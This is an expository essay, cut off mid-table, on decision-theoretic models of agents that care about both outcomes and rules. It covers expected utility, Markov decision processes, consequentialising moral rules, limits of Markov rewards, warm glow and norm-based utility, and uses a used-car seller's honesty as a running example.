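# Formal models of agents that care about both outcomes and rules, and how well they describe human desires

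## The question, the basic terms and a test case

Decision theory usually describes an agent by what it wants to bring about. The agent ranks the possible results of its choices, weighs them by how likely they are, and picks the act with the best prospects. Much of human motivation fits this picture fairly well. People save money to have it later, and take medicine to get well. Other motives seem to concern the act itself. Someone keeps a promise that no longer serves a purpose, or refuses to lie even when lying would do some good. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several formal models of an agent that cares about both results and rules. They disagree about which of these models work, and about whether motives like promise-keeping are separate from desires for results at all.

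In October 2024, Vladimir Slepnev posted *An argument that consequentialism is incomplete* on the forum LessWrong under the name cousin_it. He argued that consequentialism, roughly the practice of judging choices by what they lead to, describes "only a subset of my wishes". A commenter replied that a better language for agents with both consequentialist and non-consequentialist parts was certainly possible and would help describe humans, but doubted that human desires have any non-consequentialist parts.

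The reply's two claims are independent, although together they sound almost contradictory. A formalism for mixed agents could be useful even if every human desire is ultimately a desire for some result, because people who cannot work out the results may follow rules instead, and a model of their behaviour would then have to include those rules. It could also turn out that some human desires are about acts themselves and that ordinary utility theory still describes them well.

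### Outcomes, histories and policies

An *act* is whatever the agent can choose at a given moment. The *outcome* of a course of action is the state of the world once that course of action is over, leaving out how the world got there. The *history* is the whole sequence of states and acts, including what happens along the way. Suppose one buyer hears about a car's faulty gearbox before paying, while another pays the same price after a lie and learns of the fault a week later. If a year on both have the same car, the same money and the same knowledge of gearboxes, the two outcomes are alike and the histories differ. (Real cases rarely come apart so cleanly, since the second buyer's memory of the lie is itself part of the later state of the world.)

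Decision theorists often use "outcome" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, lets a feature of an act, such as its being a lie, count as a property of every outcome the act could lead to. This broader sense makes it possible to rewrite almost any rule as a preference over outcomes, an approach that has its own literature. The narrow sense keeps rules and outcomes separate so that they can be compared.

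A *policy* gives the agent's act, or the probability of each act, in every situation the agent could meet. A *utility function* assigns numerical scores so that the agent prefers whatever has the higher expected score. The *outcome-based part* of an agent's motivation ranks options only by their outcomes. The *rule-based part* ranks or excludes options by what kind of act they are, whatever the outcome. A *mixed agent* is one whose choices depend on both parts.

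### What the expected-utility theorem assumes and delivers

Putting a number on everything an agent might want looks like a strong psychological assumption. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s makes it look weaker, because the theorem starts from preferences alone and derives the numbers. It concerns *lotteries*, options that yield each of several outcomes with a known probability, and it rests on four conditions:

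- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place inside a larger lottery, and changing nothing else, never makes that lottery worse.

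An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

Here each O is a possible outcome of the lottery L, and the matching p is its probability. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the agent's choices determine everything else about u. For example, suppose a trader prefers a profit of 10 to a profit of 6, and 6 to nothing. If we set the utility of 10 at 1 and the utility of nothing at 0, and she is indifferent between a sure 6 and a 70 per cent chance of 10 and otherwise nothing, then the utility of 6 is 0.7. In money, 6 is 0.6 of 10, and the difference reflects her caution about risk.

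The result applies to agents who can be *represented* as maximising expected utility, whether or not they actually calculate it. It does not specify what counts as part of an outcome, which is the source of most of the difficulties with rules.

Two of the conditions have well-known critics. One objection to Continuity is that many people feel no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. This answer works less well for someone who holds that no gain, however large, justifies any chance of killing an innocent person. If she means it, the mixture that Continuity requires does not exist, and no utility function of this kind represents her preferences.

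In the 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that conflict with Independence. Consistent with his description are the answers people give to two problems that each involve drawing one of a hundred tickets. In the first, many people take 2,400 dollars for certain over a lottery that pays 2,500 on 33 tickets, 2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. In the second, many of the same people prefer 2,500 dollars on 33 tickets to 2,400 on 34. The two problems differ only in what the other 66 tickets pay, and within each problem those tickets pay the same whichever option one takes. Independence therefore implies that they should not affect the choice, but for many people they do.

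### Acting over time

The standard model for an agent that acts repeatedly, rather than facing a single lottery, is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, the acts available in each state, the probability that a given act in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and act, so the present state must include anything from the past that affects them. The agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over the long run.

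In their textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of systems that learn from reward), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto use the example of a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge, which restores the battery. With illustrative numbers, the reward is 2 for searching, 1 for waiting and 0 for recharging. Searching on high charge leaves the battery low 30 per cent of the time. Searching on low charge runs it flat 60 per cent of the time, and then someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, which receives a reward of −3.

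A robot that always waits earns 1 per step. One that always searches also averages 1 per step, because it spends two thirds of its time on high charge, earning 2 per step, and one third on low charge, losing 1 per step on average. A robot that searches on high charge and recharges on low earns about 1.54 per step, and no other policy does better. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning* also gives this policy as optimal on its basic settings. If the reward for a rescue is zero there, searching on low charge becomes as good as recharging.

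This robot's score is the sum of the rewards it collects along the way, so it depends on the robot's history and not just the final state. Strictly speaking, then, the robot is not a pure case of wanting results, though it looks like one. A Markov decision process can also reward an act as such, and Sutton and Barto note in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that part of a state may consist of memory of what came before. A designer could therefore include "has made a promise" among the states and reward the robot for keeping the promise. Knowing that an agent solves a Markov decision process thus tells us very little about whether it is outcome-based, rule-based or mixed.

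### Four uses of "consequentialist"

Slepnev's title refers to consequentialism, which means different things in different fields. In moral philosophy, it is the theory that whether an act is morally right depends only on consequences. On a broad definition, even implausible theories qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of the view that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. Philosophers disagree about whether the definition should also require *agent-neutrality*, meaning that the value of a result must not depend on who is evaluating it. This requirement excludes *agent-relative* values, which refer to the person who holds them, such as "that I do not lie" as opposed to "that there be few lies". Under the broad definition, an honest person's concern for her own honesty may count as consequentialist.

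Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses "consequentialist" to describe a type of preference. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, he describes agents with *preferences over future states*, which choose a course of action based on the state of the world after it is finished, typically long after. His example is a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and back again. If she cares which pizza she ends up eating, she is wasting money by her own standards, but if she enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, she is buying cheap entertainment. Whether the same behaviour is a mistake therefore depends on whether her preferences concern the end state or what happens before it. One reader objected that preferences about the course of events are still preferences about consequences in the physical world, which is true in a wider sense of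 "consequence" than Byrnes intended.

The word can also mean a method of deliberation in which an agent starts from a goal, works back to the acts that would achieve it, and does them. Homer's Ulysses is the standard example of doing this well. He would most like to hear the sirens while unbound and then sail home, but he foresees that once he hears them he will want to stay. So he rejects that plan and has the crew tie him to the mast. Decision theorists call this *sophisticated* choice, because Ulysses treats his own later choices as facts to plan around.

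Finally, decision theory has a principle called consequentialism that involves neither morality nor goals. Bradley and Stefánsson state it in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* as the requirement that a choice at any moment depend only on what could still occur later, not on what led up to it. Even this principle is contentious. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes the economist Mark Machina's complaint that it is a version, applied over time, of the separability that critics of expected utility reject.

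An agent can fit any one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A swindler who works back from a sum of money to each forged document is an excellent planner but may have no moral theory. A utilitarian may hardly ever calculate, because she believes that people who calculate do more harm than people with good habits. Planning can serve a rule as well as a result. For example, someone who has promised to be at a wedding abroad works back from the ceremony to the visa form. The robot with the battery may not plan at all and only follow a two-line table, "high: search; low: recharge".

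The least obvious distinction is between caring only about outcomes and looking only ahead. Suppose someone with the preferences that Allais described faces the draw in two stages. She first learns whether her ticket is one of the 66 that pay nothing. If it isn't, she chooses between 2,400 dollars for certain and a lottery that pays 2,500 on 33 of the remaining 34 tickets. Before the draw, she planned to take the lottery. Now that she can have 2,400 for certain, she may well prefer that, and a chooser who looks only ahead will take it. A *resolute* chooser, in Bradley and Stefánsson's terms, sticks to the plan. She cares only about dollars, but her choice depends on a past decision. Steele and Stefánsson find this puzzling because, if she values keeping to her plans, her description of the outcomes should already include that value, and if she doesn't, she is choosing against her own preferences.

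A person can also care only about the future without caring only about outcomes. She may ignore the past and still mind the lie she is about to tell, because that lie is in the future too. Byrnes's sense is therefore the one that matters for mixed agents, and "outcome-based" is a safer term for it.

### The car sale

A simple example is enough to distinguish the competing formal models. A seller knows that a used car has a fault. She can disclose it and make a profit of 6 (in hundreds of dollars, say), or deceive the buyer and make 10. She wants the money, but she doesn't lie to get it. Most people would expect a model of her to choose disclosure here and give up the extra 4. They would also expect profit to still matter, so that she chooses the more profitable of two honest ways to sell the car. Honest people differ on whether some sum or emergency would make her lie, and a good model would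 allow either answer.

An outcome-based agent can pass the test so far. If the seller's utility is her profit minus a penalty c for every buyer left deceived, deceiving gives her 10 − c and disclosing gives her 6, so she discloses whenever c is greater than 4.

That repair fails in *Variant A*, where deceiving this one buyer would stop a colleague from deceiving five others. Disclosing scores 6 − 5c and deceiving scores 10 − c, so she deceives, and raising the penalty c only widens the margin. Ranking the number of deceived buyers strictly ahead of profit also fails, because a theory that ranks violations above every other loss still permits one violation in order to prevent others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes about moral rights. Most people would expect the honest seller to refuse, or at least to find the choice hard, and to look for another way to stop the colleague.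 They would not expect her to treat her own lie as equivalent to one of her colleague's, though they might excuse her for deceiving the buyer if the stakes were much higher than five bad car deals.

In *variant B* her choice takes effect only with probability p. Otherwise the sale falls through, and the result is the same whatever she chose. Independence implies that if she strictly prefers disclosure when p is 1, she must prefer it at every p above zero, since the two options differ only when the sale goes ahead. That seems right for an honest person, who doesn't start lying because the deal will probably collapse. But small probabilities cause trouble for strict rules. Steele and Stefánsson observe that if a ban on killing innocents takes priority over everything else, it could override all other considerations, because very many acts carry some tiny chance of killing someone. Very many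 remarks about a used car also carry some chance of misleading the buyer. A realistic seller would give up some profit to avoid an even chance of deceiving someone, but would not give up the whole sale to avoid a one in a million chance.

In *Variant C*, the seller would like to tell the buyer that the car has never been in an accident, but she herself isn't sure that this is true. A rule against saying anything false would keep her silent about nearly everything. If the rule forbade only statements she believes to be false, she could get around it by never looking at the service records. Most people would want her response to depend on how much she doubts the statement. With a trace of doubt, she makes it. With serious doubt, she checks the records if that is easy, or tells the buyer that she doesn't know. If she is nearly certain that the statement is false, she treats making it as a lie.

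## Rewriting rules as preferences over outcomes

In variant A, the seller's penalty failed because it applied to every deceived buyer, whoever had deceived them. It could instead apply only when she herself has deceived someone. The arithmetic hardly changes, but the outcome now has to include who did what, which is part of the history under the narrow definition of an outcome. Philosophers call this way of turning a rule into a ranking of outcomes *consequentialising*, and some have claimed that it works for every plausible moral theory.

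### The recipe

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the standard method for turning rules into preferences over outcomes from a 1993 article by the philosopher James Dreier. The method is to include every feature of an act that is relevant under a theory in the description of the act's consequences. For example, a ban on breaking promises becomes the claim that a broken promise is a bad consequence.

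For the car sale, we start from the verdict that the seller should disclose the fault. We then describe the two outcomes so that they include the act and who did it: "profit 6, and I have disclosed" and "profit 10, and I have deceived". Finally, we rank the first higher. A penalty of 5 on "I have deceived" is enough, since 10 − 5 = 5, which is below 6. The seller still cares about profit, so she prefers an honest sale worth 7 to one worth 6. She would also lie for any profit above 11. For example, a lie that brought in 12 would be worth 12 − 5 = 7 to her, which is more than 6. For a seller who would not lie for any profit, Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) gives the usual translation of an absolute ban, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies.

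There is also a fully mechanical version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls the Footian Procedure, after the philosopher Philippa Foot. It ranks the outcome of every act the original theory permits above the outcome of every available act the theory forbids. The ranking depends only on the theory's verdicts, so no one has to judge what makes the outcomes good or bad.

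Economists have their own reasons for counting an act as part of its outcome. Sen (1997) argued in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who chooses. He distinguished the *culmination outcome*, what people end up with, from the *comprehensive outcome*, which also includes how they came to have it. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair, but he won't rush to take it himself. He would end up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcome differs. A comprehensive outcome is close to what the previous section called a history, so Sen's proposal amounts to counting people with preferences over histories as maximisers.

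### Whose lie it is, and when she tells it

In variant A, one lie by her would prevent five by a colleague. If every deceived buyer carries a penalty of 5, lying scores 5 and refusing scores 6 − 25 = −19, so she lies. If only her own deceptions count, lying still scores 5 but refusing scores 6, so she refuses.

This repair makes the ranking agent-relative. In a parallel case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking his own. If broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, and Abe should break his. A ranking of outcomes can give the common verdict that he shouldn't only if Abe's ranking differs from a bystander's. Sen's *Rights and Agency* (1982) had already described moralities with this structure, calling them *evaluator-relative*. Regan's *Against Evaluator Relativity* (1983) illustrates them with two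 fathers, each of whom must promote a total that gives more weight to his own children's welfare.

The seller can also care about her colleague's lies. Suppose each of them lowers her score by some smaller amount e. Refusing then scores 6 − 5e, which is more than 5 as long as e is below 0.2. If e is 0.1, she won't lie to prevent five lies, but she will lie to prevent more than ten. That seems a fair model of someone who takes her own honesty seriously but isn't fanatical about it.

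Even so, the ranking oddly favors lying today when all the lies are hers. Suppose she owes money to a lender, and she knows that unless she deceives today's buyer and repays the lender, she will deceive five buyers tomorrow under pressure. Leaving tomorrow's profits aside, lying today scores 5 and refusing scores 6 − 25 = −19. These are the same scores as in variant A before the repair, and restricting the penalty to her own lies doesn't change them because every lie is hers. To make her refuse, the value must be time-relative as well as agent-relative, since today's ranking has to count each of tomorrow's lies at less than 0.2, although tomorrow she will count each of them at 5.

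Intuitions are weaker here. One wants to tell her to refuse both today and tomorrow. The case arises only because she treats tomorrow's lies as facts to plan around, as Ulysses did with his longing for the sirens. But many people who believe in rules of this kind think that one may not break them now in order to break them less often later.

A time-relative ranking can also make her lose money. Suppose that today she subtracts 0.1 for each lie she will tell tomorrow, and someone offers her a contract under which she will deceive a buyer tomorrow for an extra profit of 4. By today's ranking the contract is worth 3.9, so she would pay 1 to get it. Tomorrow she will value disclosure at 6 and deception at 5, so she would pay a half to get out. She will then have spent 1.5 to end up back where she started. She could avoid this by counting the act of signing such a contract as a deception in itself,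 but then the designer of the ranking would have to foresee every way of arranging a lie in advance.

### Rules that resist the recipe

Brown set out to show that some theories resist the treatment, and he gave his opponents generous terms. An outcome, for him, is an entire possible world, so it can include anything at all. A choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds she could bring about. A moral theory picks out the permitted worlds in each situation. It counts as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the permitted ones are always those at the top. (A complete ranking is one that compares every pair.) Brown proves that a theory meets this definition exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

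- Agent neutrality: if two agents face the same set of worlds, the theory permits them the same ones.
- No moral dilemmas: in every situation, the theory permits at least one option.
- Dominance: if the theory permits x and forbids y in one situation, it forbids y in every situation where x is also available.

A strict ban on one's own lies violates agent neutrality. If we must choose between a world where only you lie and a world where only I lie, the ban requires me to choose the first and you to choose the second. A list of absolute bans violates the second condition if an agent can ever be unable to obey all of them.

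Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a version of utilitarianism on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best available act would. Suppose the options are worth 120, 100 and 80. The threshold is 96, so 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If the first option is worth 60 instead of 120, the threshold drops to 80, and both 100 and 80 are permissible. No fixed ranking can put 80 below 100 in the first case and level with it in the second.

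The obvious answer to the first exclusion is to make the ranking agent-relative, so that it ranks pairs of a world and a person in it instead of worlds. Brown replies that there is then never exactly one ranking that fits a theory's verdicts. Nobody ever has to choose between the seller's position in one world and her colleague's position in another, so one can change how such positions compare without changing any verdict. He concludes that agent-relative views are incompatible with the idea of a single good that everyone ought to maximise. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, also reserves the word "consequentialism" for theories that give all agents the same aim, partly to keep the contrast with rival theories sharp. Neither argument shows that agent-relative rankings are incoherent, and Brown explicitly says he is not claiming that they are.

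Most of this dispute is irrelevant when we are describing one agent rather than defining a moral theory. A model of the seller needs only her ranking, so agent neutrality doesn't matter. Nor do moral dilemmas, because even someone who thinks all her options are wrong ends up doing something. Only Dominance still matters, and a person can violate it. Someone who accepts any offer within 20 per cent of the best one violates it in the same way as Brown's theory. But we can repair this too, by treating "80 when 120 was on offer" and "80 when 100 was the most on offer" as different outcomes, so that Dominance no longer connects the two choices. Brown notices a similar loophole in his own argument. If we consider only realistic choices, you and I may never face the same set of worlds, and agent neutrality then excludes nothing. His limits hold only if we fix the description of outcomes in advance.

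### Any behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that an agent with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way and still be maximising its utility.

Any policy that gives a definite act in every situation maximises some utility function over histories. One such function gives a history the score 1 if every act in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent who follows the policy is certain to score 1, the maximum, and any chance of departing from it lowers the expected score. A seller who discloses faults in cars whose number plates end in an odd digit and deceives the buyers of all other cars therefore maximises a utility function of this kind, just as an honest seller does. Only deliberate randomising cannot be made strictly best in this way, because the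 expected score of a coin toss between two acts is the average of their scores and so cannot exceed both.

This seems to conflict with a well-known argument that coherent behaviour requires a more ordinary utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the source of the pizza customer example, gives a popular version. Suppose she has a utility u for the pizza she ends up with, and a cent is worth k to her. If she pays a cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, then u(mushroom) − k > u(pineapple). If she then pays a cent to swap back, u(pineapple) − k > u(mushroom). Adding the two gives −2k > 0, which is impossible. No utility function over pizzas and money fits her choices, and each round leaves her with the same pizza and two cents less. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The lesson is that an agent who cares about future states, and doesn't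 want to waste resources by her own standards, should act as if maximising a utility function over those states.

This argument doesn't work against the customer in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* who enjoys making the waiter run. If each trip is worth three cents to her, she gains a net two cents' worth of pleasure on every swap. Yudkowsky's and Shah's claims are compatible because they concern preferences over different things. A money pump is a problem for an agent only if we have already ruled out that she cares about what happens along the way. It doesn't show that the honest seller is irrational to pass up 4 in profit. Nor does Shah's construction support the suspicion that the honest seller is secretly after results, because it fits her and the number-plate seller equally well.

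A commenter on the same essay suggested that restricting preferences to end states might not block the construction. A state would score 0 if it appears in one of the preferred histories and −1 if it doesn't. Since the laws of physics are reversible, a sufficiently detailed end state determines everything that led to it, so a ranking of end states could reproduce a ranking of histories. The commenter added that an agent built this way would in effect be imitating an agent of another kind. The distinction between outcomes and histories therefore matters only if outcomes are described coarsely, for example in terms of the money, the car and what the buyer knows.

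### What rewards on states and acts cannot express

Designers of learning systems do fix the description in advance. In a Markov decision process, the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). A reward of −5 for deceiving a buyer applies to both the original car sale and variant A, because it penalizes the agent's own act. Some other simple rules can't be expressed with such a reward.

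Suppose a seller alternates between a northern and a southern town, and in each she can offer either a warranty or a discount. She thinks it unfair to treat the towns differently but doesn't mind which offer she makes. We want rewards that make two policies best, "warranty in both" and "discount in both", and make the two mixed policies worse. Let M be the total reward from one visit to each town under either fair policy:

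N(warranty) + S(warranty) = M

N(discount) + S(discount) = M

Here N and S are the rewards in the north and the south. The two mixed policies use the same four numbers in different pairs, so their totals add up to 2M. If M is the best possible total, neither can exceed M, so both must equal M. Whatever rewards we choose, treating the towns differently is exactly as good as treating them alike. Discounting later rewards complicates the sums but doesn't change the result.

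David Abel and colleagues (2021) use an example of this form in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. It has two states and two acts, and a policy is acceptable if it takes different acts in the two states. This is the same problem with the act labels swapped in one state. They also consider tasks that rank policies and tasks that rank histories, and find that each kind includes some that no Markov reward can express.

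A reward can express the fair seller's preferences once the state includes a record of her last offer, because it can then favor a matching one. The theorem is therefore about what a reward can do with a given description of the world, much like Brown's limits. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023) showed that a reward can represent an agent's preferences over histories only if they meet the four conditions of the expected-utility theorem and a fifth. The fifth is that putting the same first step before two possible futures may shrink the difference in their value, but only by a factor that depends on that step. The fair seller breaks this condition because she prefers to offer a warranty in the south if she offered one in the north, but a discount if she offered a discount, and no such factor can reverse a preference.

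Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2023) that a single Markovian reward can't express most tasks that combine several objectives, most attitudes to risk, or most tasks that depend on what could happen as well as what does. Using a richer formalism doesn't simply solve the problem. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Rohan Subramani and colleagues compared seventeen ways of stating an objective. Two of them, reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and linear temporal logic, which expresses conditions such as "always" and "eventually", can each express a task that the other can't. None of the seventeen is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

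### Representing, predicting and explaining

If we may put anything we like into the outcomes, the rewriting adds no information as a way of representing behaviour. The number-plate seller's utility function contains nothing beyond her policy, and we could write it down only because we already had the policy.

*Predicting* her behaviour is harder, and it makes the rewriting testable. Suppose honesty would bring the seller 6, and we have seen her refuse to lie for 10 but agree to lie for 12. Her penalty for lying must then be between 4 and 6, so we can predict that she will refuse to lie for 9 and agree to lie for 13. If she refuses to lie for 13, the model is wrong. We could always make it fit by adding a detail to the outcome, such as that the buyer was elderly, but this improves the model only if the detail also helps predict what she does in other sales.

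Some philosophers rewrite rules as preferences because this gives them answers in new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them *pragmatic* consequentialisers and gives the example of Seth Lazar, who rewrites his own rule-based theory so that he can apply decision theory to it when the facts are uncertain. Suppose, in Variant C, that saying the car has never been in an accident would raise the price by 1, and that the seller treats a false claim like any other deception. With a penalty of 5, she makes the claim if the chance that it is false is below 20 per cent. Most people would want her response to depend on the probability. With a penalty of 50, she makes the claim only if the chance is below 2 per cent. Yet both penalties make her disclose in the original sale, so the rule's verdicts in cases of certainty don't determine how strong the rule is. Someone has to choose the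 penalty, and the rewritten theory's justification depends on the justification for that choice.

Critics object most strongly to the claim that these theories explain the behaviour. Regan accepts that an evaluator-relative theory can be consistent, but denies that its evaluations explain why acts are right. Suppose a bystander approves of the seller's refusal in variant A, although by his own ranking five deceived buyers are worse than one. Asked why she was right, he can only say that the consequences were best from her point of view, an evaluation he doesn't share. He could define "best from her point of view" as "what she was supposed to bring about", but then goodness plays no part in the explanation. Sen had compared moral points of view to physical ones, noting that Mount Everest may be beautiful from the south but not from the east. Regan objects that we know why Everest looks different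 from different places, because different light reaches the eye, but that nothing similar explains how a broken leg could be morally worse from the father's position.

Consequentialisers who mean their theories seriously answer that there are independent reasons to accept the seller's ranking. People have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, so Abe should blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for letting two others break theirs. Most of us also find it fitting for a parent to prefer her own child's safety to a stranger's. We can make these judgements about what people ought to prefer without first deciding which act is right. A consequentialiser of this type adjusts the ranking and the verdicts to fit each other, and will give up some verdicts if they require an absurd ranking. Her theory then doesn't perfectly match the original rule, but she hasn't simply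 derived the ranking from the rule.

A related objection concerns motive. The philosopher Christopher Howard considers someone who refuses to kill one person although the mafia will otherwise kill five. He argues that the rewriting bases her refusal on her wish to keep her own hands clean, when it should be based on the value of the person she would have killed. The encyclopedia's reply is that respect for the victim may be why she ought to prefer not to kill him, and this preference may in turn be why killing him is wrong. The reply shows that the two accounts are compatible, but not that including the preference adds anything. Hurley, in *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, argues that including it distorts the agent's reasons, because it replaces reasons to act with reasons to bring it about that she acts.

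Being able to translate one moral theory into another's terms doesn't settle which is right, because translation works in every direction. Kantians hold that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity, so one could "Kantianise" utilitarianism by adding that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximises happiness. Dreier and other *notational* consequentialisers conclude that there is nothing to settle. They think two theories that agree about every act in every possible world differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit.

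That may be true of moral theories, but it is less convincing as a claim about desires, since a desire has causes and can change. Imagine two sellers who both act as if deceiving a buyer lowered their utility by 5. One is afraid of being sued, and the other thinks the buyer is entitled to the truth. As long as the law stays the same, a single utility function describes them both. If the government abolishes the penalties for misleading buyers, the first seller no longer loses any utility by deceiving one, while the second still loses 5. A utility function that includes the state of the law could represent this difference, but to write it down we would first need to know why each seller had been honest.

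## Adding a value for the act itself

The simplest mixed agent adds two numbers. One is the value of an option's outcome. The other is an *act value*, which depends only on what kind of act the option is:

score = value of the outcome + value of the act

If deceiving has an act value of −c and disclosing an act value of 0, the seller in the car sale deceives only if c is below 4, just as with the earlier penalty on "I have deceived". The two work in the same way as long as her choice is certain to take effect. If it might not, the act value still applies as soon as she chooses to deceive, whereas the penalty applies only if a buyer ends up deceived. Economists have used this difference to test whether people place a value on the act itself.

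### A price for breaking the rule

With an act cost of c, the seller will lie for any extra profit above c. This seems to describe much of everyday honesty, since many people who wouldn't lie to sell a car would lie to keep their house.

The seller can also count other people's lies as part of the outcome. If each deceived buyer lowers the outcome's value by 1, deceiving scores 9 − c, so she discloses in the original sale if c is above 3. In variant A, refusing to lie scores 6 − 5 = 1, so she refuses only if c is above 8. Sellers with c = 5 and c = 9 both disclose in the original sale, but only the seller with c = 9 refuses to lie when lying would prevent other lies.

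The additive form works less well for rules that people feel have no price. Psychologists call the values behind such rules *sacred*. *The price of your soul*, a study of how the brain processes these values, defines them as values that people resist trading off, particularly for money. In the additive form, enough money can outweigh any finite c. Making c infinite prevents this, but then telling one lie and telling ten both score minus infinity, so a seller who cannot avoid lying altogether has no reason to lie less. Other models avoid this problem by removing forbidden options before comparing the rest.

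### Warm glow

The best-known act value in economics comes from research on charity. When the government taxes donors and gives the money to a charity they support, they cut their own gifts by much less than the tax. A donor who cared only about outcomes would care how much money a shelter has and how much she has left, but not who gave the shelter its money. If the government taxed her 20 dollars and passed the money on to the shelter, she would cut her own gift by exactly 20, because that would restore both amounts.

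In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) explained this by assuming that donors also value their own gift in itself, an effect known as *warm glow*. The donor's utility is a function U(x, G, g) of the money she keeps (x), the shelter's total (G) and her own gift (g).

For example, suppose she has 100 dollars and is the shelter's only donor. Without a warm glow, her score is ln x + ln G, where the logarithms make each further dollar count for less than the one before. She gives 50 dollars without the tax and 30 with it, so the shelter has 50 either way. If we add ln g for the gift itself, she gives about 67 dollars without the tax and 51 with it. The tax now reduces her gift by about 16 dollars rather than 20, so the shelter's total rises from about 67 to about 71 dollars.

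The formula doesn't specify why her own gift matters to her. Andreoni mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible reasons, as well as the warm glow. If g stands for a pleasant feeling she will have afterwards, that feeling is part of the outcome, so she still cares only about outcomes.

Evren and Minardi (2011) proposed a way to tell warm glow apart from other motives. On their account, a person who experiences warm glow wants selfish options to be available even if she plans to act unselfishly. Suppose the car seller could install a tamper-proof service record that made lying impossible. She has a reason to turn it down if she enjoys being honest when she could have lied, but not if she simply refuses to lie.

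### Norms measured separately from choices

Anyone can pick an act value after the fact to fit whatever a person did. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), avoided this by measuring it first, with people who never made the choice themselves. Their formula for the utility of an act a is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the act brings in and V is how much the person values that money. N(a) is a rating of how socially appropriate the act is, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much she cares about such ratings.

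To find N, the researchers had 199 participants read about a situation and rate each possible act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Participants could earn extra money by matching the most common rating in their session, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would say rather than their own opinions.

Each participant rated one of two versions of the same game. In the giving version, one person receives 10 dollars and decides how much to give to a stranger who has nothing. In the taking version, both start with 5 dollars, and she can give or take up to 5. The possible final splits are the same, so someone who cares only about who ends up with what should choose the same split in both versions. But participants rated ending up with 8 dollars to the stranger's 2 at −0.44 if she gave 2 and −0.67 if she took 3. They rated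 ending up with all 10 at −0.80 in the giving version and −0.90 in the taking version, and an even split at 0.87 and 0.93.

Suppose a person has a γ of 2.8 and values money dollar for dollar. In the giving version, keeping everything scores 10 − 0.80 × 2.8 = 7.76 and splitting evenly scores 5 + 0.87 × 2.8 = 7.44, so she keeps it all. In the taking version, the scores are 7.48 and 7.60, so she splits evenly. Krupka and Weber predicted that the taking version would produce more even splits. They also predicted that, among people who didn't split evenly, more would take everything, because the ratings of the splits in between drop furthest. They report that the ratings explained a considerable part of the variation in behaviour across their own and earlier experiments. Participants were willing to give up roughly 5 dollars to do something appropriate rather than inappropriate.

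This is more informative than a penalty fitted to past choices, because the same method could supply a rating for the seller's lie in variant A before anyone faces the choice. But N measures what people expect others to approve of. Someone with a high γ may believe in the norm or may only fear being disliked for breaking it, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

### Homo moralis

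It is also possible to derive an act value from the payoffs themselves. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider two people who have the same options. If π(x, y) is the payoff to someone who does x when the other does y, their agent maximises

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

The second term is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. It depends only on her own act, so it is an act value, and κ is its weight. An agent with a κ of 0, *homo oeconomicus*, maximises her own payoff. An agent with a κ of 1, *homo kantiensis*, named after Immanuel Kant, does whatever would be best if everyone did the same.

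The prisoner's dilemma shows what the weight does. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

| The other person | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | She cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 3(1 − κ) + 3κ = 3 | 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ | κ > 1/2 |
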